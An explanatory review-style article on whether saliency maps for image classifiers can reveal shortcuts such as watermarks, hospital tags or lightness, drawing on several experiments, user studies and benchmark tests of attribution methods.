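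Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test picture, once with the watermark and once without it. They used five methods: Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients, and Deconvolution, an older technique by Zeiler and Fergus that sends signals backwards through the network. They measured the relative importance of the watermark as

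$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean absolute relevance of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean absolute relevance of all pixels}}$$

so a value of 2 means that the pixels under the watermark are twice as relevant as the average pixel.

There are several possible reasons for a bright watermark, and each predicts a different result:

- If maps highlight informative features, the value should be much higher for the shortcut networks than for the others.
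- If they highlight suppressors as well, it should also be high for the balanced networks, which may have learned to subtract the watermark from the picture.
- If they highlight unfamiliar things, it should be high only for the clean networks.
- If they highlight whatever stands out visually, it should be high for all three.

These are the averages for cat pictures. The figures for dogs with a watermark are slightly lower. The last two rows don't use a network. One applies an edge filter to the picture, and the other uses the pixel values as the map.

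| Method | Shortcut networks, with watermark | Balanced networks, with watermark | Clean networks, with watermark | All networks, without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 to 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03 to 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03 to 1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08 to 1.19 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99 to 1.13 |
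| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| Pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

Adding the watermark raised the value for every method and every kind of network. The watermark's presence explained between 45 percent (Deconvolution) and 67 percent (LRP-ε) of the variation in the scores. Whether a network came from the shortcut or the balanced version explained only 2 to 3 percent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how much a structure stands out and hardly depend on what the network learned. The results were similar when the watermark appeared at random positions.

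The shortcut networks' maps also failed to highlight the watermark's absence, another case in which the relevant evidence is something missing from the image. When the watermark is always in the same position, its absence is as informative as its presence, since four in five pictures with it show a dog and four in five without it show a cat. Yet on pictures without the watermark, the maps gave that area only about average relevance.

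### The blind spot of the black baseline

Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the pixel values reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same, and the newly trained networks performed almost exactly as well. The shortcut networks' AUROC again fell from 0.92 to 0.78 when the watermark became uninformative. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the relevance of its area for all three kinds of network. Integrated Gradients gave the same result for the shortcut and balanced networks and no visible change for the clean ones.

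Integrated Gradients can give the same pixel different relevance when the image encoding is reversed, largely because it multiplies by (pixel − baseline) and the usual baseline is an image of zeros. Suppose a network adds 2b to its score for a watermark pixel of brightness b = 0.9. In the normal encoding, the pixel's value is 0.9 and its relevance is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. In the reversed encoding, its value is u = 1 − b = 0.1 and the same function is 2 − 2u, so its relevance is −2 × 0.1 = −0.2. The two networks respond identically to the picture, but the pixel's relevance is much smaller in magnitude in the reversed encoding because the baseline of zeros now represents a white image.

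With the normal encoding, dark pixels lose relevance instead, as with the black ball on a white background. If the photographer's tag had been printed in black letters, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would have given zero relevance to every fully black pixel in the letters, because those pixels equal the baseline. If the network detected the contrast between the letters and light paper, the map could still be bright there, but all the relevance would be on the paper.

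A white baseline makes black pixels visible in the map and hides white ones instead. One can compare maps drawn with each baseline, although a mid-grey mark that looks important in both may have a positive value in one and a negative value in the other.

This factor doesn't explain every result. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more relevance after the reversal, even though LRP-αβ also uses pixel values when it distributes relevance. Clark and colleagues think these two methods respond more to edges. The edge filter the researchers used compares each pixel with its four neighbours, and its absolute output is the same in both encodings.

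A correct map of a convolutional network could look like the output of an edge filter, because such networks respond to edges. The reversed encoding is stronger evidence against the maps, because it greatly changed them without changing the pictures or how well the networks performed.

### A shortcut that has no location

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used the overall lightness of the picture as the shortcut, which, unlike a watermark, isn't confined to one part of the picture. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and gave the network each pixel's hue, lightness and saturation instead of its red, green and blue values. In the shortcut version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter.

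Networks trained on the shortcut version had an AUROC of 0.97 on pictures with the same bias. This fell to 0.64 on balanced pictures, where a dark vehicle was as common as a dark animal, and to 0.87 on pictures with normalised lightness. Networks trained on the balanced version had an AUROC of about 0.89 on all three sets.

A map with one number per pixel cannot show the lightness shortcut, because every pixel is part of it. Clark and colleagues could look for it only because lightness was a separate input. They measured the share of total relevance assigned to the lightness values. With four of the five methods, this share was higher for brightened pictures than for darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been informative during training. Darkness was as good a sign of an animal as brightness was of a vehicle, so the share should have been similar for both if the maps reflected the evidence.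 Multiplying by the lightness value, which is low in a dark picture, would produce this imbalance.

Deconvolution was the exception. For the balanced networks and those trained on normalised pictures, its scores did not depend on how light the picture was. For the shortcut networks, it gave lightness more relevance in both darkened and brightened pictures, as a method that reveals the shortcut should. But the effect was small, and Deconvolution had not separated the shortcut networks from the others in the watermark experiment. An auditor would also not normally have lightness as a separate input.

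### How far the maps depend on the network

These results do not fully support the claim that the maps hardly depend on the network. The clean networks were trained without watermarks, but watermarks still affected their output. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 on the balanced ones and 0.85 on those where mostly dogs had the watermark. The larger drop in the last case suggests that the watermark tended to push these networks towards "cat". A map that highlights the watermark may therefore correctly show that it influenced their output.

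The balanced networks may also have used the watermark, as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which hide this possibility. If one watermark pixel adds 3 to the score and its neighbour subtracts 3, the watermark as a whole has no effect on the score, but both pixels look important. So all three kinds of network may have used or reacted to the watermark, each for a different reason, and the maps may have been right to show it.

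The figure of 2 to 3 percent also understates the effect of training. Clark and colleagues calculated it from pictures with and without the watermark together, and the large difference between these two groups makes any other difference seem small. Judging from their published means and standard errors, the choice between shortcut and balanced training explains roughly 10 to 20 percent of the variation among pictures with the watermark, depending on the method. These scores are averages over five networks, so the share would probably be lower for a single network.

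The study was also limited to one type of small network and each method's default settings. Clark and colleagues justify the defaults by pointing out that users can't tune a method to highlight the right regions when they don't know which regions are right. They also did not control the information in the animals themselves, and in some pictures the animals might have received as much relevance as the watermark.

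Lapuschkin and colleagues' deep network is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, that maps simply highlight whatever stands out. If that were true, removing the tag from the horse picture should have changed this network's map as well, but the map stayed the same. The network's average map for horses was also brightest near the centre of the picture, not in the corner with the tag. But the evidence that the map stayed the same comes from a single example, and the tag may have been less conspicuous than Clark and colleagues' large logo.

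Comparisons between networks also suggest that training has some effect on the maps. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average the relevance within named parts of many pictures, such as "person" or "rock". They trained one network on photographs of actions that always took place in typical surroundings, such as climbing on a rock wall, and another on a more varied mixture. In the three classes they show, the second network's maps assigned more relevance to the person and generally less to the surroundings. The second network's training pictures were also randomly cropped and mirrored, so the more varied mixture may not be the only cause of the difference.

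Hinns and Martens argue that a relevance score means little unless it is compared with something, such as another part of the picture or another network. In their watermark experiment on pictures of horses and zebras, the watermark's average relevance was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane. Clark and colleagues' results show that such comparisons can also mislead. Comparing the watermark with the rest of the picture would raise suspicion about all three kinds of network, including the two without the shortcut. Comparing a shortcut network with a clean one would be worse, because the watermark has more relevance in the clean one. A network trained on balanced pictures would be a better reference, but making one requires knowing about the watermark in advance.

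The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks that had not learned to use it as a shortcut, so there is good reason not to infer a shortcut from a highlighted watermark. The results do not show that the maps are independent of the network.

### Explaining the model or the data

One objection is that an explanation should describe the model, whatever is true of the data. On this view, the wall pixel's score of −2 is right, because the model subtracts that pixel. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe the disagreement using two kinds of Shapley values. Interventional Shapley values, which they call "true to the model", fill in an absent feature without regard to the other features. Observational Shapley values, which they call "true to the data", fill it in with values that are probable given the other features.

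They trained a linear model to predict deaths from four measurements, including age and waist circumference. Body mass index was not among them. Interventional Shapley values gave it no importance, while observational ones did, because it is correlated with measurements that the model used. Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the explanation:

- For a loan model, Chen and colleagues replaced applicants' features with average values, in order of their importance. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, so it is more useful to someone who wants a different decision from this model.
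- For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking found more of the 40. It gives credit to informative genes that the model had left out in favour of similar ones.

Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses. Sarpong and Commey cite disagreement among other researchers. One group recommends interventional values in almost all cases, while another rejects them for risk management because computing them requires running the model on combinations of features that never occur.

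Observational Shapley values do not solve the problem of suppressors either. Suppose the lighting d in the wall example is equally often 0, 2 or 4, and the picture has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. The object pixel alone could come from a light object at d = 2 or a dark one at d = 4, so the expected output is 0. The expected output given only the wall pixel is also 0. The two pixels together give an output of 1, so each gets a Shapley value of ½. The wall pixel gets this credit even though it is informative only in combination with the object pixel.

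Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If someone paints over the wall in the photograph, x₂ changes while x₁ stays the same, and the output changes, so in one sense the model uses the wall. If someone turns up the lamp, both pixels brighten by the same amount and the output stays the same, so in another sense the model is insensitive to the lighting, which is what the wall pixel records. A map that describes the function reflects the effect of painting the wall, but a user who wants to know whether the model depends on the lighting could mistake this for the effect of turning up the lamp.

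Haufe and colleagues argue that even a correct description of the function a model computes isn't enough for finding faults in models and data, making scientific discoveries or choosing what to change in the world. Their argument is strongest for audits. If someone removed the watermark's influence from a balanced network because a map highlighted it, the network might become less accurate, since it may need those pixels to correct for the watermark.

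Clark and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart by combining the trained model with a separate test of whether each feature is associated with the label. If the model uses a feature that is associated with the label, that feature may be a shortcut or legitimate evidence, and someone who knows the subject has to decide which. If the model uses a feature that has no such association, the feature may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with others.

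Testing whether part of a photograph carries information about the answer works for a watermark but rarely for a single pixel, because the same position can show a paw in one picture and grass in the next. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to look at the highlighted corner and recognise the watermark before they could count how many horse pictures had it.

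## Searching for a shortcut nobody has thought of

The researchers who discovered the photographer's tag had pictures containing it, and they recognised it when a map highlighted it. People checking a model may not have pictures that contain the shortcut, and may not recognise it if they do. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, which a hospital is about to start using. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

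If someone tells her to check the tags, she can pick X-rays with tags, draw their maps and look only at the tags. Without the hint, she has to discover the shortcut without knowing which X-rays to pick or what would be suspicious. Suppose 2 percent of her X-rays have a tag. If she looks at the maps of 20 random X-rays, the probability that at least one has a tag is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If her X-rays all come from a hospital that doesn't use tags, the probability is zero.

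Published results from such audits are mixed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports that explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered faults that were not obvious, such as a pneumonia network's reliance on hospital markers in chest X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues cite several user studies in which people struggled to find faults even with explanations. They point out that in the successful cases, the researchers often already knew about or suspected the shortcut.

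### Networks with a planted shortcut

To test both tasks, Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in three collections of training images: hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each shortcut marked one class, such as the pre-puberty group among the hand X-rays. There were three kinds:

- a *tag* with the hospital initials "MGH";
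- a pair of vertical *stripes*;
- a *blur* that puts the background out of focus.

They trained convolutional networks on these images and measured how far each network relied on its shortcut. Their spurious score is the probability that adding the signal c to an image moves it into the marked class j, counted over images that the network had put in some other class:

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big[f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

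If the network puts 100 X-rays in other age groups, and moves 90 of them to the pre-puberty group when a tag is added, the score is 0.9. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut. Networks with scores below 0.1 for every signal and every class counted as normal.

Calculating this score doesn't require a map. An engineer who suspects the tags can test them directly by pasting one into a few hundred X-rays, so she needs the map mainly when she doesn't suspect a particular shortcut.

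### What the maps showed

The researchers compared maps with a standard measure of visual similarity, S, which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. In the formulas below, E_s is the map of a network with the shortcut, E_n is the map of a normal network, x⁺ is an image with the signal and x is an image without it. G is the ground-truth explanation, which puts all the relevance on the signal.

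| Measure | Formula | What it compares | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | S(E_s(x⁺), G) | the map of a tagged image with the correct map | high |
| Cause for concern | S(E_s(x), E_n(x)) | the two networks' maps of an image without a tag | low |
| False alarm | S(E_n(x⁺), E_s(x⁺)) | the two networks' maps of a tagged image | low |

The second measure applies to an engineer who has no tagged X-rays. If the faulty network's maps look just like a normal network's, she can't tell from them that anything is wrong. These are the results for the hand X-rays. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

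| Method | Known signal: tag | Known signal: blur | Cause for concern: tag | Cause for concern: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

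All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, and Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for the stripes. The maps hardly matched the blurred background. On the other two tasks, the known-signal scores were 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. The blur may score lower because blurring removes fine detail, so the network's evidence is partly the absence of that detail. But the blur result is less certain than the table suggests, because another table in the paper's appendix, apparently of the same comparison, gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for hand X-rays.

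Even when a map highlighted the tag, this was weak evidence that the network used it. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks had a similarity of 0.76 to a map that highlights only the tag, compared with 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag. Clark and colleagues later found the same with watermarks.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, by which the first three methods' low scores mean that the faulty networks' maps did look different from a normal network's. The shortcut may not have caused those differences, though, because the maps of two normal networks trained from different starting points might differ as much. The paper doesn't include that comparison. In any case, the engineer has only one network and can't compare its maps with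 those of a normal one.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a user-defined concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them explicitly. The scores for other concepts, such as the wrist, gave no sign of a problem. The second method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. A common check on such a ranking is the share of top images that belong to the correct class. This share rose when the network had a shortcut, so an engineer who relied on it would feel more confident about the faulty network.

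All three planted signals, even the blur, have a definite location, so the researchers could draw a correct map for each. Their results therefore don't cover shortcuts that have no specific location, such as the overall brightness of an X-ray, which might reveal the scanner that took it.

### Reviewers with and without a warning

In the second half of the study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). A random group of them received a warning about possible spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, but only 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners in the field. The table shows the median ratings:

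| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network with shortcut, no warning | Network with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty network. When people were warned, only TCAV, which requires someone to define the suspicious concept first, brought the median rating below the middle of the scale. The warning did not change the median rating of people who saw SmoothGrad maps, so even confirming a suspicion was difficult for them.

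People who hadn't been warned did rate the faulty network lower with SmoothGrad maps (3) than without any explanation (4), and the paper marks the difference as statistically significant. A rating of 3 indicates doubt, which might lead a careful engineer to investigate further. The ratings don't show whether anyone identified the shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), had already found a similar gap between what maps show and what people decide. They trained a network on birds in front of a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. It then classified 97 percent of the backgrounds correctly with no animal in the picture, and the maps from the methods they tested put relevance on the background. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed networks with various faults. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating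 was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one with a spurious signal. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said the faulty network's maps didn't highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it.

The same participants rejected networks trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. In a related test on birds and dogs, the maps of a mislabelled training image looked much the same whether the network had learned the right label or the wrong one. Reviewers cannot rely on wrong predictions to detect a shortcut, because the network's answers are usually right as long as the shortcut is present.

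### Information that people cannot see

People may miss a shortcut even when the maps contain some trace of it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the information in the maps separately from people's ability to use it.

They first objected that the three measures are hard to interpret, since nobody knows what score a useless explanation would get. The measures also can't rank different kinds of explanation, because each kind needs its own measure of similarity. To demonstrate the first problem, they made artificial maps for networks that distinguish hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the shortcut. When the stripe influenced the network, the ideal maps highlighted it or the place where it would be. Otherwise, they highlighted the shape. Other maps contained only noise.

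| Maps | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | EDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Only noise | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

The first three columns barely distinguish perfect maps from useless ones. This objection may apply less strongly to the original study, since Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images. The scores evidently depend heavily on the kind of maps and how researchers prepare them.

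The last column shows the Explainer Divergence Score, the alternative that Cardozo and colleagues propose. For each shortcut, they train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that don't. They compute explanations from 70 networks of each kind and use them to train a separate classifier, the detector, to tell the two kinds apart. The score is the detector's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

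The idea comes from information theory. Let P_s be the distribution of maps from networks with the shortcut, and P_n the distribution of maps from the others. The Jensen–Shannon divergence D_JS between them is 0 bits if they are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap at all. If both kinds of map are equally common, the best possible detector has an average loss of

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_s, P_n)$$

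so its loss would reveal how much information the maps contain about the shortcut. A real detector falls short of the best one by an unknown amount, which is why Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

They applied the score to two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. One of their shortcuts, faint random noise over the whole picture, has no location. In each cell, the first number is for dSprites and the second for 3dshapes:

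| Shortcut | Integrated Gradients maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Noise everywhere | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

All three kinds of explanation did better than guessing. The maps did best on 3dshapes and the influential images on dSprites, while the extracted concepts were usually last. On 3dshapes, the detector was almost always right even for pictures that contained no shortcut and belonged to a class the shortcut didn't mark. The ideal maps had given a score of only 0.49 for such pictures, because there was nothing to highlight. So the detector must have used some other trace in the real maps, which Cardozo and colleagues say would not be obvious to a person.

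This shows that the information exists, but the engineer can't use it in the same way. The detector learned from labelled maps from networks with that same shortcut. To train her own, she would need to know about the tags and then train many networks with and without them. The detector may instead have recognised some other effect of the different training data, unrelated to how the networks made their decisions.

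### What people notice when they have a map

A map can also affect which explanations people consider. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each of 14 photographs, participants first studied 12 similar examples and the network's answers. Six were correct detections, three were misses and three were false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples. The network's scores were shown to half of those who saw maps and half of those who didn't. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

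People with maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for people without them (p = 0.045). The scores made no significant difference. Both groups did worse than the 71 percent they would have achieved by always answering "yes", because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, though participants didn't know this proportion. They were especially bad at predicting the network's errors, with 46.9 percent correct for false alarms and 36.7 percent for misses. When the network misses a cat, the map usually highlights very little, so it gives few clues about what the network failed to find.

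Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants to name two or three features the network was sensitive to. They sorted the answers into features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or fur, and general attributes, such as background, colour, contrast or lighting. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9 percent of the answers from people with maps and 54.6 percent from people without. For horses, people with maps named the legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and the background and colour less often.

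A map could plausibly have this effect. Suppose a network misses cats in dark photographs. For the cats it does recognize, the maps highlight the ears and whiskers, which are sensible places to look, but nothing in them indicates that darkness is a problem. Someone who has already written down "ears" and "whiskers" may be satisfied with that answer and have little reason to think about lighting. Without a map, they would have to compare the photographs and might notice that the failures are darker.

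The study does not prove that this happened. Participants could list only a few features, so naming the legs more often left less room to mention colour. Nobody knew whether colour or lighting mattered to this network, so people with maps may have been right to mention them less. Alqaraawi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the maps drew attention away from other attributes, and they note that preconceptions can also lead people to blame the brightness when it is not the cause.

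A later experiment gives firmer evidence that a map can be worse than no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, describes tests in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions from a few examples. Some people were shown maps of whatever naturally stands out in a picture, which contain no information about the classifier. They made worse predictions than people who were shown no explanation.

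### Pictures the engineer does not have

Even a perfect map describes only one decision about one picture. If the engineer has no tagged X-rays, she can study every map she has and still not know how the network will respond to a tag. Arguably, she doesn't need maps for the pictures she does have, because she could sort them by the network's answers and look for what each group has in common. If her pictures include tagged X-rays and nearly all of those get the same diagnosis, she might notice this without a map.

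The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. A map might suggest a shortcut that also matters in other pictures, but someone has to test that guess on them. The second half is less convincing, because people had overlooked the photographer's tag even though it was in plain view. A map can narrow down where to look, which is useful in a collection of thousands of images. However, Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study from 2021 in which maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did.

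Adebayo and colleagues recommend a much narrower use of the maps, which is to confirm that a network relies on a visible shortcut. This requires images that contain the shortcut and maps for the class it indicates. The engineer would therefore choose tagged X-rays and explain the diagnosis that she suspects the tag produces. A map of an untagged X-ray, or for a different diagnosis, can't rule out that the network relies on the tag. Because normal networks' maps also often highlighted the tag, she should still paste tags into other X-rays, or remove them from the tagged ones, before she concludes anything.

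### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Many recent user studies of saliency maps measure something other than whether people can find an unknown shortcut. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. A reassuring map of a network that relies on a shortcut could still get high ratings. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), which studies models that connect pictures with text, participants marked the parts of paintings that they considered relevant to a phrase such as "convex mirror", then ranked the maps of seven methods. This measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which parts the model uses. In the study for *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people had to tell from a heatmap which object a hidden text prompt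 had named. This tests whether a map makes its target clear, but doesn't involve a shortcut.

Two studies come closer to the engineer's problem. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) added saliency maps to concept-based explanations, and experts' accuracy rose from 75 to 81.7 percent, though with a p-value of 0.09 this could easily be chance. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), 17 people reliably told a model's right answers about documents from its wrong ones. That model generates its answer only from the region it marks on the page, and a person can check the answer by reading the document. The engineer, however, has to judge a pattern across many X-rays, which reading any one of them more closely won't reveal.

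Maps of vision transformers may be harder to interpret than those of convolutional networks. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) compares the two on pictures of coins. The convolutional networks' maps concentrated on a small, fairly constant region, such as the area around Hercules' legs, so the researchers could at least look for a pattern there. The transformer's maps were diffuse and varied greatly between pictures of the same motif. This comparison is based on the researchers' impressions, not a user study, but it suggests that newer models don't make unknown shortcuts any easier to find.

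None of these studies compares people who were warned about a shortcut with people who weren't, so they neither confirm nor overturn the 2022 findings for transformers or vision-language models. The ratings from that study may not carry over to newer models and methods, but the engineer's basic difficulty should, because changing the architecture doesn't add a tag to an X-ray that lacks one.

### Automatic search for candidates

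If people can't think of the right shortcut, software might propose some. Adebayo and colleagues tested the first step of one such method, which cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as candidate concepts. This step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

More recent systems propose candidate shortcuts in words. *DEXTER* (2025) presents one that writes reports about a classifier's biases. In its user study, 100 people rated how well the reports reflected the presence or absence of a bias. The raters had to know which bias was in question, so the study doesn't show whether the reports would alert someone who suspected nothing.

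*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program that proposes several hypotheses about a classifier, tests them on images and revises them based on the classifier's confidence. It doesn't need to start from a bright region, so it can consider properties that have no location. Its instructions are to look for biases related to the setting, to people's age, race or gender, and to lighting, angle, scale and image quality. Someone had to think of these categories, but they are broad enough to include shortcuts that nobody had specifically suspected.

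## How tests of saliency methods can miss the same aspects

An engineer who decides to use pixel-relevance maps has dozens of attribution methods to choose from, and published test scores are the obvious guide. Most of these scores come from three kinds of test:

- *Annotation tests* compare a map with a region that people have outlined.
- *Deletion tests* remove the highlighted pixels and record how far the model's score falls.
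- *Planted-feature tests* put a known signal into the training images and check whether the maps highlight it.

These tests all score a saliency map by the locations it marks. A method that could report that a photograph is too dark, or that a coloured patch is missing, would therefore get almost no extra credit on any of them.

### Agreement with radiologists

The best-known annotation test in medicine is a chest X-ray benchmark that Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues published in 2022. They compared maps from seven widely used saliency methods with radiologists' judgement on ten conditions, including lung lesions, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs. The maps were consistently worse than the radiologists at finding the diseased areas, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency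 Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* notes that Grad-CAM did best of the seven but also differed significantly from the human benchmark.

The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that the researchers suspected the maps' resolution was partly to blame. A grid of 14 by 14 numbers, stretched over an X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, has one number for each square of about 143 by 143 pixels. A map can miss the outlined region because it is this coarse, which is a fault of the map, or because the network relied on a different part of the image, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

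*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier network that sometimes detected pneumonia from the small "L" or "R" that marks the patient's left or right side on an X-ray. If the network used only that letter, a perfectly faithful map would be bright on the letter and dark on the lungs, so it would score zero. A map that highlighted the lungs in every X-ray would score much higher, even if it were made without using the network.

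Their own network, MedicalPatchNet, helps to separate the two explanations. It cuts an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 square patches and gives each patch a score for each condition without looking at the others. The overall score is the plain average,

$$Z = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

where z_i is the score of patch i. A map of these 64 numbers is exact by construction, since nothing else enters the decision. (A smoother version averages the patch scores over shifted copies of the X-ray.) Wienholt and colleagues tested the maps on CheXlocalize, the collection of outlined X-rays from the 2022 benchmark. The mean hit rate, which is how often a map's highest point falls inside the radiologists' outline, was 48.5 percent. For Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network that classified equally well, it was 37.6 percent.

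Even maps of this kind missed the outline more than half the time. Some misses may be due to the coarse patches, because a patch can contain the edge of a lesion while most of its area lies outside it. In the other cases, the network probably used something the radiologists had not outlined. The gain over Grad-CAM is also hard to interpret, because both the map and the network changed. A network that evaluates each patch separately may rely more on visible lesions than one that processes the whole chest image.

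*Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* describes the same ambiguity in networks that diagnose drowning from CT scans of bodies. In one case that a network missed, the map highlighted dry airways but not the fluid-filled airways or the fluid around the lungs. The paper suggests that the network relies more on dry airways because their edges are sharp. This is plausible, but it assumes that the map correctly shows what the network used, which is what an annotation test is supposed to check. The annotators also did not fully agree, since one left out the lung area and the rest included it.

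Outlines also restrict which conditions a benchmark can include. The networks in the MedicalPatchNet study learned 14 labels, but CheXlocalize has outlines for only ten of them, and "No Finding" is not one of the ten. A radiologist calls an X-ray normal because signs of disease are absent, so there is nothing to outline. A radiologist can outline an enlarged heart, but the sign of disease is the heart's width, and a map could match the outline perfectly even if the network had used the heart's texture. *Saliency-Bench*, a broader benchmark that also relies on annotated images, has the same limits.

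### Removing pixels in order of importance

Deletion tests, which also graded the wavelet maps, use the model instead of human judges. The software removes the K patches of an image in order of relevance and records the class score after each step. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image without its k most relevant patches, the area under the curve of scores is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{S_c(x^{(k-1)}) + S_c(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

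In a deletion test, a smaller area under the score curve is better because it means the score fell early. In an insertion test, which adds pixels instead of removing them, a larger area is better. A similar measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop in the score over all the steps, and higher values are better.

The two-pixel classifiers AND, OR and average can get different deletion scores for the same map. With both pixels on, all three have the Shapley map (½, ½). As the pixels are removed one at a time, AND outputs 1, 0, 0; OR outputs 1, 1, 0; and the average outputs 1, ½, 0. The areas under these curves are ¼, ¾ and ½. Removing the pixels in the other order gives the same areas, so the differences are due entirely to the classifiers. Deletion scores can therefore be used to compare methods on the same network and image, but a good score does not establish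 that a map is good in any absolute sense. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses the OR case as an objection to the test itself, because whichever pixel is removed first appears useless.

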